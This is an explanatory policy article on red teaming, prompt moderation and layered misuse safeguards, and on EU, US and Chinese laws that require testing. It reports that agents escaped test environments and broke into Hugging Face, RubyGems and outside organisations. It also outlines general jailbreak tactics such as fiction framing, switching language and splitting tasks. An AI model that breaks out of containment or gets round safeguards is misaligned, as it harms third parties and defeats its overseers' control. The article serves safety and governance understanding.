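# Red teaming and prompt moderation as baseline duties of general-purpose AI developers

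## What red teaming and prompt moderation are

Red teaming and prompt moderation are two of the main ways developers try to stop people from misusing general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models and image generators, can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. The developer is the organisation that trains and releases the model (EU law says "provider"). Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output or reveal a dangerous ability, so that the developer can fix the fault. EU law calls this "adversarial testing". Prompt moderation means automatically screening users' requests and the model's answers, and blocking those flagged as harmful. Both began as voluntary practices, and some governments now require parts of them by law.

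### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The chatbot is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner, and every request passes through those servers. The developer can stop this request at four points.

In prompt moderation, a classifier, usually a smaller model, first scores a request as harmful or harmless. If the score is above a chosen cutoff, the main model doesn't answer. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview, lists the usual ways to build such a filter. People label examples or score user inputs and model outputs, and language models can do some of the judging. Blocked requests aren't always refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a classifier that sends blocked biology requests to a less capable model.

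If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse because of its refusal training. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This data consists of examples of how to respond to irresponsible requests and human ratings of the model's replies. The training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak, which is a way of wording or arranging requests, can still get it to answer them. Clifford mentions changing the language and presenting the question as fiction, both of which once worked on leading models.

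If the model starts to answer, another classifier can screen the answer. This catches some harmful requests that looked innocent, because a useful answer to them has to contain the dangerous material in some form.

The last point comes after the conversation, when the developer can respond to a user whose requests the filters keep blocking by flagging the account, sending a warning, reducing access or banning the user. Reviewing the account may also catch someone who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and asks for them in separate conversations, where no single request would trigger a filter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, lists the same layers for the company's GPT-6 Astra model: refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection. It also reports work on safeguards that take account of earlier conversations.

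Engineers call this stacking "defence-in-depth". If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and missed them independently, one in a thousand would get through all three. But a disguise that fools the request classifier may well fool the model too, so the actual share is likely to be higher, and testers can find out how much higher only by attacking the whole stack.

### How a red team works

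Red teaming comes from computer security, where a red team plays the adversary to show defenders what a real one would do. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming is a recent form of this practice and still lacks much of its discipline, such as formal procedures and realistic imitation of particular attackers. They also note that programmers can often repair a software flaw with a small change to the code, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix.

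Red teamers first choose which harm to test for and what kind of attacker to assume. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to turn a usage rule ("users may not do this") into a requirement that testers can check ("safeguards must prevent users from doing this"), and to specify whom the safeguards must stop. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not delay a trained chemist. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives an example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its testers wanted participants to represent someone with a little technical training, so they recruited people using a minimum level of knowledge and a maximum level of expertise for each field.

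Red teamers then try to make the model misbehave. In an early and unusually well-documented Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot behave badly in open conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people.

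Crowdworkers are good at finding insults and bad advice, but they're of little use for judging whether a virology protocol would work, so developers hire specialists for that. Because people are slow and expensive, developers also use models as attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote test questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier scored the answers. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies, along with leaks of private training data.

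Developers can use the same data to score a chatbot's replies and to make them less harmful. Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices between replies to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. One version of the chatbot drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful. Another was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for replies that scored well. For comparison, the team included a plain model and one with only a written prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

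Workers attacked all of these models without knowing which one they had been given. The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while size made no clear difference to the others. The version that chose among sixteen drafts was the hardest to attack at every size, though the team noticed that it tended to avoid harm by being evasive. The model with only a written prompt was not significantly harder to attack than the plain model, which contradicted the team's earlier results from fixed test questions. That last finding is a good argument for red teaming in general, because a person, unlike a fixed list of questions, can adapt when the model resists.

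After the developer fixes the weaknesses found, the red team attacks the model again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they no longer worked, then tested the model with its newest automated attackers. The AI Security Institute wants retesting to continue after release because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were sufficient at launch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, stresses that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

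### Dangerous ability and working safeguards

Testers check whether a model has a dangerous ability and, separately, whether its safeguards keep users from accessing that ability. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability, so testers who want to measure ability need a version with the safeguards disabled or bypassed. To test the safeguards, they need the complete product that users get.

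Two of Anthropic's models from 2026 show how much safeguards can change test results. In Anthropic's tests of skill at exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 did far better than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cybersecurity work and pass it to that model. Testing only Fable 5 as sold would have badly underrated what the company could build, and testing only Mythos 5 would have overrated what a Fable 5 user could get, provided that the classifiers hold.

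When testing ability, developers want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine. Alarming output about chemistry may give no uplift if the same text is in any library. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the most direct way to measure uplift, a trial that estimates it from the difference in performance between a group working with the model and a comparable group working without it. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers also rely on automated question sets and expert judgement.

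### Attack success and false positives

The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden output. The rate depends on judgment, because a person, or more often a program, has to decide what counts as success.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It then applied eight common scoring methods to identical outputs from two of Meta's Llama models. Under one type of attack, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer. Two scorers disagreed about which model was weaker. One gave rates of 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer, while the other gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). Some of the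 disagreement was error, since one scorer marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different views of whether any reply that complies is harmful, or only one that could do damage. The exact percentages matter little, because the human labels came from one person and the models are old, but the warning about comparing rates from different studies seems solid.

The number of attempts also matters. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed less than 7% of the time, so a test of single attempts would make the safeguards look much safer. The ten-attempt trend charted in the 2026 edition is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model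 reads, so it is only indirect evidence about users who ask for weapons help. More recent figures are better, though they measure something narrower. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before counting the classifiers around the model.

A developer could push the attack success rate to zero by blocking everything, so that rate needs to be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% means 100,000 harmless requests blocked daily, quite possibly more than the number of malicious requests. Anthropic says it drew the boundary of its biology classifier to include a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign, and later changed the classifier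 to block fewer of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise pairs safe handling of harmful requests with avoidance of needless refusals.

### Who can apply a safeguard

Everything so far has assumed a hosted model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or "weights". If a user sends the request about the nerve agent to a downloaded copy, it never reaches the developer, who has no account to review. The user can also switch off any filter that came with the download and undo the refusals with further fine-tuning. The developer cannot recall the copies.

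The remaining safeguards for open-weight models are mostly applied before release. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts this among the most durable defences available, but notes that a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a source of documents. Red teaming also differs for these models, because a realistic attacker may retrain the model as well as prompt it.

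A deployer often sits between the developer and the user. This is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. Downstream misuse, meaning harmful use of a model after release, can come from users or from people who build on the model or alter it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes in its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that classifiers and user monitoring may suit companies that configure a model for their own products, as well as developers. With an open-weight model, the deployer may be the only party able to run these tools.

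### Why weapons and child abuse material

Lists of what a model must never do vary widely, but nearly all include helping with weapons of mass destruction and producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell offer a test that helps explain why. They think a restriction on what a model can do is most justified when the harm is especially severe, when later measures (such as removing content from social media or punishing offenders) aren't enough on their own, and when the restriction does little to hinder legitimate users.

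CSAM passes easily because the harm is grave, most countries make it a crime to produce or possess the material (though laws differ on wholly synthetic images), and hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for it. Weapons pass on severity. The AI Security Institute gives the possible scale of harm as its reason for testing chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons almost everywhere, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI and Chemical Bio Weapons* (2024) warns that AI could reverse fifty years of progress towards abolishing chemical weapons. Nobody has a lawful need for a plan of attack, but much of the related knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question about a pathogen, so false positives are a much bigger problem for weapons filters than for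 CSAM filters.

Abuse imagery and weapons also differ in how their harms add up. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 prevents most of the harm from abuse imagery, since every image does harm. It may achieve little against weapons if a patient attacker can keep asking and needs only one correct answer. Clifford's worry that a single case of misuse could eventually be catastrophic applies to weapons, not to a single image. However, the harm from an image is complete as soon as the model produces it, while an attacker with a correct answer about a weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. Controls on the sale of ingredients can still hinder them.

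Developers' safety documents reflect this split, perhaps more than they should. Bengio and colleagues found that most companies' plans for severe risks cover CBRN weapons, while only a minority cover child sexual exploitation. Companies tend to address child safety in routine product testing instead. For example, the table of contents of a 2026 Anthropic report on one of its models lists child safety next to the standard sets of harmful and benign requests.

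### From the first papers to current practice

The two studies from 2022, one with crowdworkers and one with an attacking model, set the pattern that developers still follow. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had voluntarily committed to testing their systems before release, partly with outside experts, for risks such as biological and cyber misuse. Later that year the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine practices for developers of the most capable models, such as setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause if the matching safeguards are missing.

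At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. Twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria. These promises led several companies to add extra safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to judge whether companies comply, since no standard outside audit exists and, as Bengio and colleagues note, companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

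According to the 2026 report, nearly all leading models go through adversarial training, in which developers collect successful attacks and train the model to handle them. More and more systems combine a model trained this way with filters on requests and answers. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but conclude that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behaviour. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Training against known attacks still leaves models open to unknown ones.

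The most recent survey of the field is *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues published on 28 August 2026 through GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It covers extreme misuse by non-state actors, chiefly CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and sorts current safeguards into five practices. Filtering the data before training and applying training techniques afterwards, such as refusal training, both act on the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply while the model is in use. The fifth practice, evaluation before release, helps developers decide whether to release the model, on what conditions and with which safeguards.

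Access control is the one measure missing from the nerve-agent example. A developer can check who its customers are and give only vetted customers access to the most dangerous abilities, so the person asking may never reach a model that could answer.

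## Legal duties to test: the EU AI Act and California's disclosure law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to attack their own models and document the results. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish breaches until a year later. California's lighter law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

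### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use a model. Because regulators can't measure that directly, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer carries out. A developer whose model passes this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, abilities and number of users.

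Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks, so a red team that only provokes rude answers wouldn't satisfy the article. The article doesn't specify how many testers to use, which attacks to try or what score the model must reach, and it doesn't require testers from outside the company.

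The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks more generally, protect the model and its hardware against intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Article 55 does not mention prompt moderation. A developer may need filters to mitigate a risk well enough, but it can argue that another measure is enough.

General-purpose models outside this class escape all of these duties. As the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. None of that involves attacking the model, filtering its answers or reporting an incident. An image generator trained on a modest budget could be very good at producing abuse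 imagery and still owe nothing under Article 55, unless the Commission designated it. (Separate rules decide when someone who alters another company's model takes on a developer's duties.)

The threshold of 10^25 operations is also likely to cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed guidance on Article 55 assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or use measures other than computing power.

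### What the Code of Practice adds

That guidance is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it is the easiest way to show compliance until official technical standards exist. A developer that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

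The part that matters for misuse is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with CBRN attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- humans losing control of a model

For CBRN weapons, the chapter counts a model as risky if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. This is close to the idea of uplift.

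CSAM is not on the list and appears only once, in an appendix, among many examples that signatories should draw on when they look for further systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but much weaker image generators can already produce CSAM. A developer could therefore conclude in good faith that CSAM falls outside the chapter. The EU has since dealt with sexual images separately, through a 2026 amendment to Article 5 of the Act.

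For each risk, signatories evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The chapter lists red teaming as one example, alongside question sets, uplift studies and other methods. It is stricter about testers, who must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a skilled chemist, for example, a handful of naive questions is not an adequate test. Where appropriate, testers get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, which is generous given how quickly companies now release models.

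Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. The second is for a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

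After release, an adequate number of independent evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules for what they publish, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections may prove more useful than the access itself, because they allow outsiders to publish findings a company would rather keep quiet.

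The chapter lists prompt moderation and refusal training as example safeguards, but requires neither. Any safeguard a signatory chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. It must also consider how the model reaches users. A good classifier may be enough for a hosted model, but a developer that publishes the weights would have a much harder time arguing that a filter is robust, because users can remove it.

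Under the chapter, signatories define levels of danger for each of the four risks, mostly by what the model can do, and decide in advance which safeguards each level requires. They must leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing and for the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable by these criteria, they may not go ahead with the model until they have reduced it. The chapter sets no pass mark like the one China sets for filtering, so it holds each company to its own standard but leaves it a good deal of freedom in choosing that standard.

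The developer normally sends the AI Office a report justifying the release by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. Because the samples are random, a company can't fill the report with its most flattering examples. The developer generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

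The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. That would give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so the chapter also tells signatories to monitor police reports, news, social media and research papers.

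A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions but leads to no harm is at most a "near miss". The developer may have to revise its report on the model, but the jailbreak doesn't start any of these deadlines. This seems like a weakness for rare and catastrophic harms, because near misses are nearly all the evidence a regulator will get before the first disaster.

### How far the Code answers the charge of "security theater"

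Before the Code existed, Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether red teaming could support regulation at all. They reviewed recent industry exercises and the research literature. The exercises differed in almost every respect, including their purpose (which was often vague), the version of the model under attack, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies may do useful red teaming in private, but argued that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

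Under Article 55 alone, a company could run a short exercise against weak attackers, file the notes, and claim to have conducted and documented adversarial testing. The Code makes that much harder. It specifies the purpose of testing for four risks and requires the developer to write down scenarios for each. It also calls for testing the least protected version of the model as well as the safeguards. Its provisions on time, access and expertise address most of the gaps Feffer and colleagues found in how exercises are conducted, but many of them depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which companies will interpret in their own favour.

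A developer must also use the results to decide whether to proceed, and may not do so if the risk is unacceptable. But the developer sets the criteria for what is acceptable. Two companies could get identical results when testing whether their models help with biological weapons and reach opposite conclusions. Both would comply with the Code as long as each followed its own criteria and could justify them.

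The Code's reporting rules do the least to meet the objection, at least for the public. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details from it. They send the full results to the AI Office, so whether European red teaming is more than theatre depends largely on whether the Office has enough competent people to read the reports and act on them.

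### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. According to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, procedural rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August. They cover how developers give the Commission technical access and how it picks independent experts to help.

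The Office has few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures the same week: 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had recommended a safety unit of 100. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the powers, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and the Office's small staff leaves it little choice.

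The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September, the date some news reports give for the requests themselves. More than 30 companies received one. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions about safety went only to some developers of the most advanced models. These questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores such a request can face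 a second one and then a fine.

A second round followed in October, prompted by particular incidents. During the summer an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

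These break-ins would be the first real test of Article 55, but not of its rules on misuse. The cases concern containment and incident reporting, because no user asked for the break-ins and the models went beyond what their testers intended. They have also exposed a dispute over whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus and describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market.

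The dispute matters less for misuse by the public, because people outside the company usually can't use a model before its release. It could still affect red teaming indirectly. If the Act applies only from release, the AI Office would have no firm basis for intervening while a developer is still deciding how to test, when criticism of a bad test plan would be easiest to act on.

OpenAI has already failed to file one required incident report, about a case in May in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged this, as Soares notes. It could not fine anyone in May, and there is no sign yet that OpenAI has faced any consequences for the omission.

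### From White House promises to SB 53

The United States first relied on voluntary commitments, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and nine more made later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, which included testing models before release. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

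These scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't show that a company did nothing. A firm might guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. But the public couldn't tell such a firm from one that had forgotten its promise, which is a problem for any system that relies on reputation to keep companies honest. Companies that broke a commitment also faced no set penalty.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is meant to fix both problems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

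A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- how the company decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- what safeguards it applies and how it judges whether they are good enough
- how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- how it protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents

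The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the developer's duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

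The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model's output doesn't count if substantially the same information is publicly available elsewhere, which is a version of the uplift test. The definition doesn't cover CSAM.

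The main difference between SB 53 and Article 55 is that SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test. A company whose framework promises two months of red teaming for biological weapons before every release breaks the law if it stops after one month, while a competitor that promises only a week complies if it completes that week. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, though publication gives them a reason to promise more, since researchers, journalists and customers can compare the frameworks. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

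Supporters see SB 53 mainly as a way to learn. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, develops the argument. It says that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a middle course because companies design their own practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies can check their claims.

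SB 53's means of checking compliance are undeveloped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that the state will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It treats this as a reason not to copy the law nationally. Ziosi and colleagues are much more favorable to SB 53, but they also write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat this as work for the next stage.

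California's legislature has since tried to fill the gap. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers had passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. The article also shows how hard it is for evaluators to be independent. When the evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as those involved in the attack. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but few evaluators could pay for that much access themselves, and an evaluator that relies on the company for its tools can investigate only for as long as the company cooperates.

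### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act is the law most similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the Act requires companies to explain how they test but doesn't specify which tests to run. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a transparency bill for the largest models.

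No federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, and the proposals in Congress differ. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as a comprehensive safety bill for frontier models. The draft would stop states from passing laws that target model development. Insurance Journal (2026) took this to mean that states could no longer require tests before release, though they could still regulate how people use AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that state transparency laws such as Illinois's would survive, and quoted critics who think states should continue to lead on AI regulation.

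Two later bills would instead add federal powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents it as a response to the Hugging Face incident. In September Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before the June draft appeared, but *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

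### The proposal for mandatory independent tests

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a draft federal law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. The draft would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems outright. It refers to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. It goes further than SB 53, which lets the company choose its tests, and further than the EU Code, which lets a developer release a model without outside evaluators if it can't find any. Because the draft covers use as well as deployment, it also seems to apply to models that a company uses only internally.

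The record so far gives this proposal some support. Voluntary promises produced patchy disclosure, and under SB 53 a weak test plan is lawful as long as the company publishes it and follows it. Developers also have an interest in finding that their own models are safe enough to sell.

The main argument against such mandates is that nobody yet knows what the test should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument in comments on another framework that requires checks before release. It notes that even CBRN and cyber abilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that the framework left a government centre to develop them later with the companies being tested. The framework also attached duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against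 critical infrastructure, the Institute points out, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

This objection is stronger against the draft's ban on the most dangerous systems than against its duty to let independent testers in and disclose what they find. A ban needs a line between legal and illegal models, but Wan and colleagues found that a measured attack success rate can vary several-fold with the scoring method. Companies would dispute every point on such a scale. The testing duty needs much less agreement, because testers can use several methods and report where the results differ. The EU has already written most of that duty into its Code without settling on a single test.

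A shortage of evaluators is the more practical difficulty. California's plan to certify verifiers allows until 2028, and the EU Code makes an exception for developers that can't find qualified evaluators. If Congress made independent tests a condition of release tomorrow, companies would have to wait for a small number of organisations or use weaker ones, and using weaker ones could easily produce the security theatre that Feffer and colleagues described. A mandate could start with the few most capable models and with CBRN weapons, where the possible harm is greatest and evaluators have the most experience. Testers would still need public money, or they would continue to depend on the companies they test.

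## China's pass marks for filtering

China tests chatbot safeguards against published thresholds. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it normally has to report that at least 90% of the model's sampled answers were acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and at most 5% of permitted ones. The same method covers political content, discrimination and commercial violations. It is a reasonable way to control common harms, but it is a poor test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

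### The 2023 measures and the filing procedure

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public there, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

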